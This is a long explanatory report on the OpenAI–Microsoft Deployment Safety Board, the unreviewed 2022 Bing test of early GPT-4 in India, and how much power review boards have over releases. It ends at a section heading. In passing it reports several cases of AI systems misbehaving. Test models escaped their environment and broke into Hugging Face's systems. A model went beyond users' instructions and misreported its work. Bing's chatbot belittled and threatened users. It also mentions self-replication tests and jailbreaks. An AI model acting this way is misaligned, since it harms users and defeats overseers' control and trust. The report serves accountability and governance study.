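# Safety review boards at OpenAI, Microsoft and other AI developers: whether tests and releases needed their approval, and whether they can stop a release

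## Background: the companies, the boards and the stages of a release

An AI developer's safety review board is an internal body that examines new models for serious risks before the public can use them. The best documented one is the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. It ran on an early form of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that neither company had yet released, and the DSB had not reviewed the test before it began. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged this in a New York Times story in June 2024. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but withdrew the denial after the story came out. People still disagree about whether a partner's small test needed the board's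 approval, and about whether such a board can stop a release that company leaders want.

### From training run to general release

A model goes through several steps before its public release, and GPT-4 went through all of them. The first is training, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that engineers trained small models in a similar way and used them to predict how the full model would perform. OpenAI finished the main training run in August 2022 and released the model on 14 March 2023. Most of the other steps took place in those seven months.

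A developer's own employees are usually the first to use a model. Internal deployment means use by the developer's staff or systems, whether before a release or without one. Not all safety frameworks, the policies that set out how developers test for severe risks and decide on release, cover it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models in internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, applies largely to models that outsiders use. The difference matters because a model can do damage before any outsider has access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

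In the next stage, invited testers try the model. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts to attack GPT-4 over six months, a practice the industry calls red teaming. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The testers came from outside OpenAI, but the company had picked them and they knew what they were testing.

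Neither is necessarily true of a flight. Microsoft uses that word for a test that shows a new feature to a share of live users while everyone else keeps the old product. Microsoft told Semafor that its chat tests in India go back to late 2020, when they used earlier models. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that some users there seem to have encountered the chatbot's erratic behavior months before it became famous elsewhere.

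In a limited preview, the company announces the product but gives access to only some of the people who want it. Microsoft opened the new Bing this way in February 2023. In an October 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft called this an "incremental release strategy", which left time to deal with problems before a broader launch. The developer does not always decide who gets access. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026).

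In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. The model may also be offered to the public as part of another company's product, which is called downstream deployment.

Any step after training could be called "deployment". OpenAI has used the word for the last stage of a model's life cycle, which runs "from pre-training to deployment". It also speaks of "iterative deployment", which, Fortune (2025) explains, involves releasing AI systems to learn from their use. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president in charge of consumer marketing, expressed a similar view in February 2023. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. If the public does part of the testing, there is no technical difference between a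 test and a release, so someone has to specify in writing which step sends a model to the review board. For the DSB, the published wording was "first release or downstream deployment".

### The partnership up to 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in late 2015. Its founders came to think they needed far more computing power than a charity could pay for, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, including $10 billion in the last round.

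Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the terms of its deal with OpenAI in May 2026, in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which the co-founder Elon Musk argues that OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission. According to Nadella's testimony, as reported by Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft supplied money, cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. In return it received OpenAI's know-how, several streams of revenue and an "exclusive" licence to make and sell products based on OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded third parties, but OpenAI kept the right to sell the technology itself. Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected commercial use.

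The deal made Microsoft's products depend on models it did not build. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft had held an exclusive licence to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. OpenAI followed GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, and then GPT-4.

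Two companies could therefore release the same model on separate timetables. Microsoft built an early version of GPT-4 into Bing and opened it to part of the public on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. Fortune (2023) noted that by then Microsoft had begun putting OpenAI's technology throughout its products. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Standard, OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it started testing ChatGPT on the public, and some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing.

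After the joint review with OpenAI, Microsoft ran a second safety review on its own, which looked at the model as part of a finished product. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service among the releases that its reviewers covered. On paper, a model intended for Bing therefore went through both reviews.

### Four bodies that readers confuse

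Four separate bodies come up in the disputes, and news reports have called two of them a "safety board". *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) used the term for a committee of OpenAI's directors. A week later, the New York Times used it for the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

| Body | Members drawn from | Start | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board (DSB) | OpenAI and Microsoft | 2021 | Reviews new models for major risks before release |
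| Nonprofit board | OpenAI's directors | Late 2015 | Governs OpenAI; could dismiss the chief executive |
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | OpenAI's staff | December 2023 | Reviews risk reports and makes recommendations to company leaders |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | OpenAI's directors | May 2024 | Oversees major model releases |

The DSB's starting date is less certain than the table suggests. Microsoft's 2023 paper says that the companies established the joint board's processes in 2021. Shaw said in June 2024 that a "predecessor" to the board had approved the GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released in early 2023. The predecessor may have been the same process under an earlier name.

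Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit board, but it held an observer role there from late 2023 until July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The board that dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 consisted of Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, according to Fan and Nguyen. Information from the DSB's side of the company did not reliably reach these directors. For example, McCauley heard about the Indian test from an employee after a board meeting, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

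Neither the SAG nor the SSC existed in 2022, so neither could have reviewed that test. Altman was one of the SSC's first leaders, and the committee initially made recommendations to OpenAI's full board. After a 90-day review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the SSC stayed with the nonprofit. Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who does not also sit on the corporation's board.

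### What a reviewer may have the power to do

A review body's name does not show what powers it has. At a minimum, a reviewer has the right to receive test results or be told of a planned release. A reviewer with the power to advise makes a recommendation, which company leaders may reject. Where a rule requires prior approval, the company must wait for the reviewer to agree before releasing anything. A reviewer with a veto can stop a release even if company leaders want it to go ahead.

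OpenAI's plan of December 2023 divided these powers among three groups. As ETV Bharat quotes the plan, the SAG would advise by sending its reports to leaders and directors at the same time, leadership was "the decision-maker", and the directors held "the right to reverse decisions", which is close to a veto. OpenAI (2025) later said the SSC has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

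When a release needs prior approval, the company must hold the model back until reviewers approve it. If directors have only a right to reverse a release, the model goes out unless they act, and they cannot reverse a release they never hear of. Even a body whose approval is required lacks a veto if executives can go ahead after it refuses. Retroactive approval, which comes after a test or release has begun, may lead to changes, but it cannot prevent users' first exposure to the model.

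The nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive was a less precise means of control. After the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him five days later. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and misreport its work, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The decision shows that safety tests can lead a company to cancel a release. But a cancellation is weak evidence that a board can block a release against executives' wishes, because executives can also cancel one on their own judgment.

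### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit creates a for-profit subsidiary; Microsoft makes its first investment |
| 2020 | Microsoft obtains an exclusive licence to GPT-3 and, late in the year, begins chat tests in India on earlier models |
| 2021 | Microsoft invests again; the two companies establish the DSB's processes |
| 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 in August; Microsoft tests an early version on Bing users in India; OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November |
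| January to March 2023 | Microsoft commits $10 billion; the new Bing enters limited preview on 7 February; OpenAI releases GPT-4 on 14 March |
| October 2023 | Microsoft describes the DSB in its paper for the UK summit |
| November 2023 | The nonprofit board dismisses Altman and reinstates him five days later |
| December 2023 | OpenAI announces the SAG |
| May to July 2024 | OpenAI forms the SSC; Kokotajlo's allegation appears, and Microsoft denies and then confirms it; Microsoft gives up its observer role |
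| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring |
| May 2026 | Nadella, Sutskever and others testify in Musk v. Altman; OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, pauses some training, and restarts its largest run on 28 August |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and cancels the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
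| October 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4 from its developer interface |

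## What the companies wrote about the joint board

The fullest company account of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is seven sentences in a 24-page paper that Microsoft prepared in October 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The British government had asked AI developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas, and Microsoft covered the DSB under "responsible capability scaling", which concerns how precautions should grow as models become more powerful. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a companion paper for the summit, offered measures that companies could consider but did not have to adopt.

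### Founding and first use

Microsoft says the two companies set up the DSB's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a thorough pre-release review of safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). No law or outside commitment required such a review yet. OpenAI's most capable language models were then in the GPT-3 family, so the companies were planning for models that did not yet exist.

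OpenAI's answer to the British government gives no founding date for the board, but in it OpenAI (2023) called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". If that is right, ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, did not qualify, and the board had no eligible release to review for at least its first year.

Microsoft wrote in its October 2023 paper that the DSB had reviewed "several frontier models, including GPT-4". A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The others must have come after GPT-4, unless the board also reviewed models that did not strictly qualify. Neither company named the other models. One may be DALL-E 3, an image generator that Microsoft called "a new frontier model" in the blog post introducing its paper. The post describes how Microsoft's own testers built on OpenAI's red teaming of DALL-E 3, but does not mention the DSB.

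### From threshold to product review

According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability thresholds together, and a model that reaches one triggers a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". A practical difficulty is that the review includes "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do, but someone has to estimate the model's abilities first to know whether it needs a review.

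In June 2023, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, answered written questions from senators who had heard him testify the month before. He wrote that some models went to "a safety board" for a more demanding review. These were generally models that OpenAI expected to have much greater and more novel abilities than its earlier ones, often because it had used far more computing power to train them. Models technically similar to those already in use did not go to the board, though they might still undergo other tests. Altman did not name the DSB or mention Microsoft in this answer, but he probably meant the DSB, since the description fits and OpenAI did not announce its Safety Advisory Group until that December.

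A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model before testing begins, but that figure is an imperfect guide to the model's ability. Four months after Altman's answer, OpenAI wrote that capability can rise dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. A threshold based mainly on training resources could miss a model that improved in this way.

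Once a model qualifies, staff write up the evidence in documents that Microsoft called "artefacts". These record how the companies identified, measured and tried to reduce the model's risks. Staff draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (its internal rules for AI products) and OpenAI's experience of releasing models. The artefacts also cover adversarial testing, or red teaming, and third-party evaluations "as appropriate", so the companies decide whether anyone from outside needs to test the model.

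OpenAI's answer to the British government describes test results that may have been in the file on GPT-4. Outside cybersecurity experts found that the model could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. The Alignment Research Center tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 sometimes shortened a tester's research on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by several hours compared with ordinary search tools. It concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone acquire such a weapon. OpenAI did not say which of these findings reached the DSB, or when.

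The joint board then reviews the model. If Altman was describing the DSB, the board could also perform further technical and social analyses or instruct employees to perform them, a power that Microsoft did not mention. The standard for passing is unclear. Senator Kennedy asked for "a specific list of tests" that a model must pass before deployment, but Altman did not give one. He said that OpenAI sometimes sets numerical targets, such as a refusal rate in a given category of risk, and at other times makes a broader judgment, for instance that its understanding of the risks has settled enough and its safeguards are sufficient. He was describing OpenAI's general practice, and the board may have used a different standard.

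Microsoft's separate product review comes last. A product has safeguards that the bare model lacks, such as content filters and standing instructions, and Microsoft wanted to measure whether they worked. Its paper uses Bing Chat as an example. Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed the model together. A Microsoft team then attacked the whole application over several rounds before the limited preview, while other testers used it as ordinary people would and looked for problems that could arise without bad intent. Microsoft also developed ways to measure harmful answers, answers with no basis in the search results, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety rules. The account leaves out both the earlier chat tests in India and the point at which the DSB considered GPT-4.

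### Review or approval

Microsoft called the DSB's work a review, while OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above a certain threshold. A company would have to wait for the board's agreement only if approval were required. Microsoft told its readers to read the two companies' answers together, which supports the interpretation that approval was required, since it would be odd to refer readers to a partner's account of a rule that didn't exist.

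The two descriptions also differ in what the board considers. Microsoft wrote about reviewing models, so a single review of GPT-4 might have covered every product that either company built on it. OpenAI wrote about approving decisions, and by that wording Microsoft's decision to put GPT-4 into Bing and OpenAI's decision to put it into ChatGPT would each have needed approval.

OpenAI was clearer than Microsoft about the limits of the board's role. The DSB dealt with deployment but not with earlier choices, such as whether to train a model of a certain size. OpenAI wrote that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the review of GPT-4, without saying what they were, and that it would use them in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it later created the Safety Advisory Group.

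Other company documents from the period contain much less about the joint board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (May 2023), Altman described months of testing for GPT-4 and a practice of releasing models to gradually larger groups, but he did not mention a joint safety board. He told senators that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board of directors and "does not control OpenAI". If OpenAI's deployments needed the DSB's approval, Microsoft's representatives on it may still have been able to hold one up, depending on how the DSB voted.

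Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, with his written answers to senators in June. He directed them to its list of safety challenges, its evaluations and its section on safeguards. His description of the card covers what OpenAI tested and changed, but not who approved the release.

A year later, Microsoft published a much longer account of its safety work, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). It has a box about the partnership with OpenAI, a chart of the bodies that oversee responsible AI at Microsoft, and a timeline of milestones going back to 2016, none of which includes the DSB. The timeline's only entry for 2021, when the companies established the board's processes, is the release of a software dashboard. Microsoft reported that another internal review, the Sensitive Uses program, had received more than 900 submissions since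 2019, but gave no figures for the DSB. Microsoft's spokesman was still referring to the board in June 2024, so the omission does not mean that the companies had closed it.

The same report gives more detail on Microsoft's own review before a launch. Senior experts look at a product team's tests and safeguards and can add recommendations or requirements. When they find gaps, they agree on further steps with the team and its leaders. Microsoft also wrote that it had learned to start with a controlled release to a limited number of users and expand in phases, because some risks only emerge during use. Treating a small release as a way to find risks fits awkwardly with the joint DSB rule, which called for a review before the first release.

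### Gaps in the published rules

These documents are good evidence of how the companies described their policy in 2023, but weaker evidence of the rule in 2022, when Microsoft ran the Indian test. Altman called his answer "a snapshot of our current approach", and both companies wrote that the DSB might change over time. Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 but gave no date for the thresholds or for the phrase "first release or downstream deployment". An earlier version of the rule could have had a narrower or broader trigger.

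Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) exists in two versions. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, refers to OpenAI's "Responsible Development Policy", while the version on Microsoft's website calls it the "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The passage on the DSB is otherwise the same in both, so the difference does not affect the rule.

Microsoft went beyond describing a policy when it said the DSB had reviewed GPT-4, but this does not prove that the companies followed the rule every time. Microsoft gave no date for the review, and a review in early 2023 would make the statement true even if some users had already tried the model. The artefacts could settle the question if they were dated, but Microsoft did not include any of them in its paper.

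The published text also lacks several rules that an outsider would need in order to judge whether a particular release complied.

| Missing rule | Closest published statement |
|---|---|
| What the thresholds are | Microsoft: the companies defined them together. Altman: "significantly greater and more novel capabilities" |
| Who sits on the board | None; the companies call it "joint" |
| How the board votes | None; OpenAI says that it "approves" decisions |
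| Whether small tests are exempt | None; Microsoft's wording sets no minimum number of users |
| What happens if a company skips the review | None |
| Who prevails if the companies disagree | None |

The board's independence is hard to judge because the companies did not say who its members were. They could have been safety specialists, executives responsible for the products under review, or a mix of the two. Microsoft described its AI Red Team, which attacks its products to find weaknesses, as independent of the teams that build them, but it did not say the same of the DSB. Microsoft did say that its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead its own Responsible AI Council, which brings senior staff together for difficult decisions. It did not explain whether the council could overrule the DSB.

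The lack of a stated penalty matters because no regulator enforced the board's reviews. According to Microsoft, the companies created the process before anyone outside required it, so in 2022 a company that skipped a review would have answered only to its partner and its own management. In 2023 both companies told governments that they supported licensing for the most capable models. Altman suggested that licence holders could be "required to perform pre-deployment risk assessments", which would have made a voluntary review a legal duty.

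A disagreement between the companies would have been the hardest test of the board, because Microsoft had both a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and access to the models themselves. OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. If OpenAI's representatives on the DSB had objected to a Microsoft launch, OpenAI could not have counted on stopping it by withholding the model. It would have had to rely on the board's unpublished rules, the contract, or Microsoft's wish to maintain a good partnership.

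## The 2022 Bing test in India

OpenAI gave Microsoft its next-generation language model in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft's search team began building it into Bing. Microsoft has admitted that it tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India later that year without prior review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Other details come from former employees who mostly heard about the test from colleagues, from reporters who interviewed insiders, and from users who could not tell which model was answering them.

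### A new model in an old chatbot

The test was easy to miss, because some Bing users in India had been chatting with a Microsoft bot, code-named Sydney, for almost two years. Tom Warren found that users in India and China had spotted Sydney in the first half of 2021 (*Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, The Verge, February 2023). A notice in the chat window at that time called it "experimental". Warren does not say whether users still saw the notice in late 2022.

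Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, called the model that arrived in the summer of 2022 "game-changing". His team connected it to Bing's search index to give it current information, and named the combination Prometheus. Warren's sources said that Sydney showed far less personality before late 2022. The timing fits the arrival of a new model, although Microsoft could also have changed the bot's instructions in those months.

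On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. According to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the bot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the bot replied that no one would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless." Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, also quotes the bot as saying, "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Gupta had provoked it somewhat, swearing at it and threatening to expose its behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

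Microsoft's customer service did not recognise the problem. The representative replied, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Semafor also quotes another user who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely.

Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine. But a hoax is unlikely, because they closely resemble what journalists got from Bing in February 2023, and Gupta posted them almost three months before those conversations made the news. The forum is now offline, though Willison points to an archived copy. The thread is first-hand evidence of how Sydney behaved in November 2022. Gupta had no way of knowing which model was running, so the thread is not evidence that early GPT-4 wrote the replies.

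Sydney also had users outside India. Ben Schmidt, a data visualisation specialist who drew attention to Gupta's post in February 2023, wrote that Microsoft seemed to have tried the bot in Indonesia too. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, answered a question about the test markets with "Mostly India and Indonesia", according to a comment under a newsletter by the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* dates the tests in both countries to some time between November 2022 and January 2023. Those dates can't cover all of Sydney's testing, which had begun two years earlier. They might fit the newer version of the bot, but no one has said whether Indonesian users received answers from early GPT-4.

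### How the board learned of the test

Only Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, has described how the DSB learned of the tests. He told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that the board heard about them through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the product more widely.

Parakhin's account is hard to reconcile with this. In February 2023 he wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues. He later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. If Microsoft's search executives had not noticed the complaints, it is unclear who passed them to a joint board. OpenAI employees may have seen them independently, or the board may have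 heard nothing until February 2023, when Bing's hostile replies were widely reported.

Kokotajlo's account, as Roose reports it, gives no date for those reports, and the date affects how much the board can be blamed. If the board knew in December 2022, it had weeks to ask Microsoft to delay the launch. If it found out only after 7 February, the product was already in public use, and the board could at most have tried to restrict it or slow its expansion.

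It is equally unclear which decision the later approval was. Frank Shaw, the Microsoft spokesman, said in June 2024 that the board had approved the tests afterwards. He had earlier said that a predecessor to the DSB approved the early 2023 release, and he may have meant the same decision. In that case, the reviewers approved the February launch, and Microsoft treated their approval as covering the Indian test as well. Or the board may have reviewed the test separately and decided that it had been acceptable.

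### The February launch

Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and expected to extend it to millions of users within weeks (Fortune, 2023). Warren's sources said the company had planned the launch event for late February but moved it forward to counter Google's rival chatbot, Bard.

The hostile replies resumed within days. Picciano's *Microsoft looks to tame the nasty side of its Bing* reproduces an Associated Press report in which the chatbot compared the agency's reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a 1990s murder. Ribas blamed very long conversations, which he said could confuse the model, but the Associated Press got defensive answers after only a handful of questions. Microsoft then limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, and soon loosened the limits slightly.

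Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had also tested Sydney on the public in India, and Gupta had described a very similar problem on the company's own forum 11 weeks before the launch. By Parakhin's account, the people in charge of the product did not see this warning.

Microsoft confirmed in mid-March that the preview had run on an early version of GPT-4, but the statement Fortune (2023) quoted covered only the weeks since the launch, not the earlier test in India.

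### Denial and reversal

The public had no reason to connect the Indian test with GPT-4 or a missed safety review until 4 June 2024, when the Times published Roose's article. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, helped organise an open letter calling for better whistleblower protection at AI companies. He cited the test as an example of how little OpenAI's safety procedures slowed its releases.

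Kokotajlo had a financial reason to stay silent, because he risked losing shares he valued at about $1.7 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. As a campaigner, he also had a reason to choose a striking example, but he was careful to present both of his claims as second-hand. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval.

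Shaw denied it, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said in a new statement that Microsoft had found "after more research" that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

This admission is the best evidence in the case, because Microsoft had already denied the story on the record and had nothing obvious to gain by withdrawing the denial. The updated Times article says that Microsoft "confirmed Mr. Kokotajlo's allegations", but Shaw confirmed only that Bing had used the model without a prior review. He did not say how the board learned of the test or whether it could have stopped the wider launch. The words "mixed in" suggest that early GPT-4 supplied only some of the answers, which makes it even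 harder to tell whether that model wrote any particular reply, including those that Gupta posted.

The NZ Herald published a syndicated copy of the article without the correction. Its account of the test ends with the statement that Shaw "disputed those claims", so anyone who relied on that copy would think that Microsoft and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the basic facts.

Early commentary had the same problem. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the open letter, said that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint and that "Microsoft denies that this happened". It called the charges "thin", though it suggested that confidentiality agreements might have kept the former employees from saying more. It also said the complaint was about improper testing, when Kokotajlo's point was that Microsoft had not obtained approval. Calling the charges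 thin was reasonable given Microsoft's denial, but much less so after Shaw changed his statement.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman in August 2024 to ask whether OpenAI had changed its review process since Microsoft's admission (Senator Warren's office, 2024). They requested a detailed list of every case in which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked what the DSB's capability threshold was, how the board made decisions, and who could veto a release.

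### What insiders added

Accounts from 2025 and 2026 contain little about the test and more about how people at OpenAI reacted to it. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote about the test in a book on Sam Altman, which the newspaper excerpted in March 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of the excerpt, says that Altman failed to tell the nonprofit board that Microsoft had run the test without approval. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) adds that the independent directors found out informally, and describes the test as the first use of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's controlled environment.

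One of these directors was Tasha McCauley. In the April 2026 New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, the employee who told her about the test after a board meeting asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test. The word "breach" suggests that at least some staff believed Microsoft had broken a rule, not merely taken advantage of an unclear one.

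The same passage quotes Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "It just was kind of completely ignored." Hilton could have meant that Microsoft ignored the review requirement or that OpenAI ignored the breach afterwards. The second reading would support Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing, but the quotation is too short to show which he meant.

Rosie Campbell testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026 that Microsoft deployed the model in India before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its readiness team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for a system that can do anything a human can. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more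 powerful", with safety processes that people followed reliably.

Campbell's view of the risk is somewhat more credible because she was criticising OpenAI, and a more alarming answer would have helped her case. Her view still allows for smaller harms, since a chatbot that tells someone they are alone and powerless can distress that person without being dangerous in the sense that safety researchers usually mean. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, made a similar argument about the precedent, saying that a review required by a rule has to take place. He was giving an opinion on governance and did not witness the test.

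| Account | Date | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta's forum post | November 2022 | First-hand, unverified | Saw the replies; could not identify the model |
| Parakhin's statements | February 2023 | First-hand company statement, partly withdrawn | Ran the division responsible for Bing |
| Kokotajlo's allegation | June 2024 | Second-hand | Heard from others about the missing approval |
| Shaw's corrected statement | June 2024 | Company admission | Microsoft's internal research |
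| Hagey's account | March 2025 | Second-hand | Interviews with insiders |
| McCauley's discovery | April 2026 | First-hand on how she found out; second-hand on the test | An employee's remark, reported by The New Yorker |
| Hilton's comment | April 2026 | First-hand on the reaction at OpenAI | Worked there at the time |
| Campbell's testimony | May 2026 | Sworn; probably second-hand on the test | Worked at OpenAI; TechCrunch does not report how she learned of it |

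### Where the accounts conflict

Microsoft's descriptions of the model changed several times. In February 2023 a spokeswoman, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that Sydney was a chat feature "based on earlier models". The Associated Press reported that month that the new Bing ran on GPT-3.5 and that Microsoft had tested a prototype in India. Ribas told the agency that Microsoft had obtained the OpenAI technology more than a year before, but that even in November it "still was not at the level that we needed". A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* passed on an anonymous tip that the new chatbot was not GPT-4. In March Microsoft confirmed that the launch version did run on GPT-4, so both the tip and the Associated Press's report of GPT-3.5 were wrong.

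Most of these statements are consistent if Sydney ran on several models over two years. Roulston may have described the 2020 version accurately and left out what Microsoft added in 2022. The New Yorker's phrase "an early version of ChatGPT" is probably a loose reference to the same thing. The exception is Shaw's first statement, which contradicts his later admission because it ruled out every OpenAI model.

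It is much less certain that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian news report from April 2026, attributes this claim to The New Yorker. The claim does not appear in the passage that thezvi quotes or in the published accounts from Kokotajlo and Campbell. Madhyamam also wrongly dates Microsoft's confirmation to after the New Yorker article, although the two members of Congress had cited that confirmation in August 2024.

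The claim may come from a different warning. Tom Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. That advice concerned the chatbot's public launch, but someone could easily have mistaken it for a warning about the Indian test, which involved the same companies and product and much the same model. Unless better evidence appears, it is safer to conclude that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the launch and may or may not have objected to the test.

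The accounts also disagree about what Altman knew. thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's excerpt, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, implying that he knew beforehand and could have prevented it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he did not tell the directors. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership was unaware of the test at the time. Altman could have learned of it afterwards but before the meeting that McCauley attended, which would fit most of the accounts. In that case he could be criticized for not telling the directors, but not for permitting the test.

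Some employees knew before the directors did, since an employee told McCauley. It is unclear whether OpenAI's representatives on the DSB were among them, because the companies have not named the DSB's members.

### What is still unknown

Microsoft has not said how many people were in the flight, so "small" could mean a few hundred users or many thousands. Public accounts also don't give exact dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Kokotajlo says the flight started that year, so it probably began between August and December. Gupta's complaint falls within that period, but it does not show when the flight began, because an older version of Sydney may have produced the replies.

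It is also unknown when the board gave the later approval, who asked for it, and whether it came with conditions. Any conditions on the February launch probably did not include a limit on the length of conversations, since Microsoft introduced its five-question cap only after the new Bing had begun insulting people.

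## Did a partner's small test need approval?

Microsoft has admitted that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) did not review its test in India beforehand, but it has never said whether the board's rules required a review. The OpenAI employee who called the test a "breach" evidently thought they did. Nobody at Microsoft has publicly argued that they didn't, so any argument for the company's side has to be drawn from its own documents and from gaps in the published rule, which called for a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment".

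### Was the rule in force?

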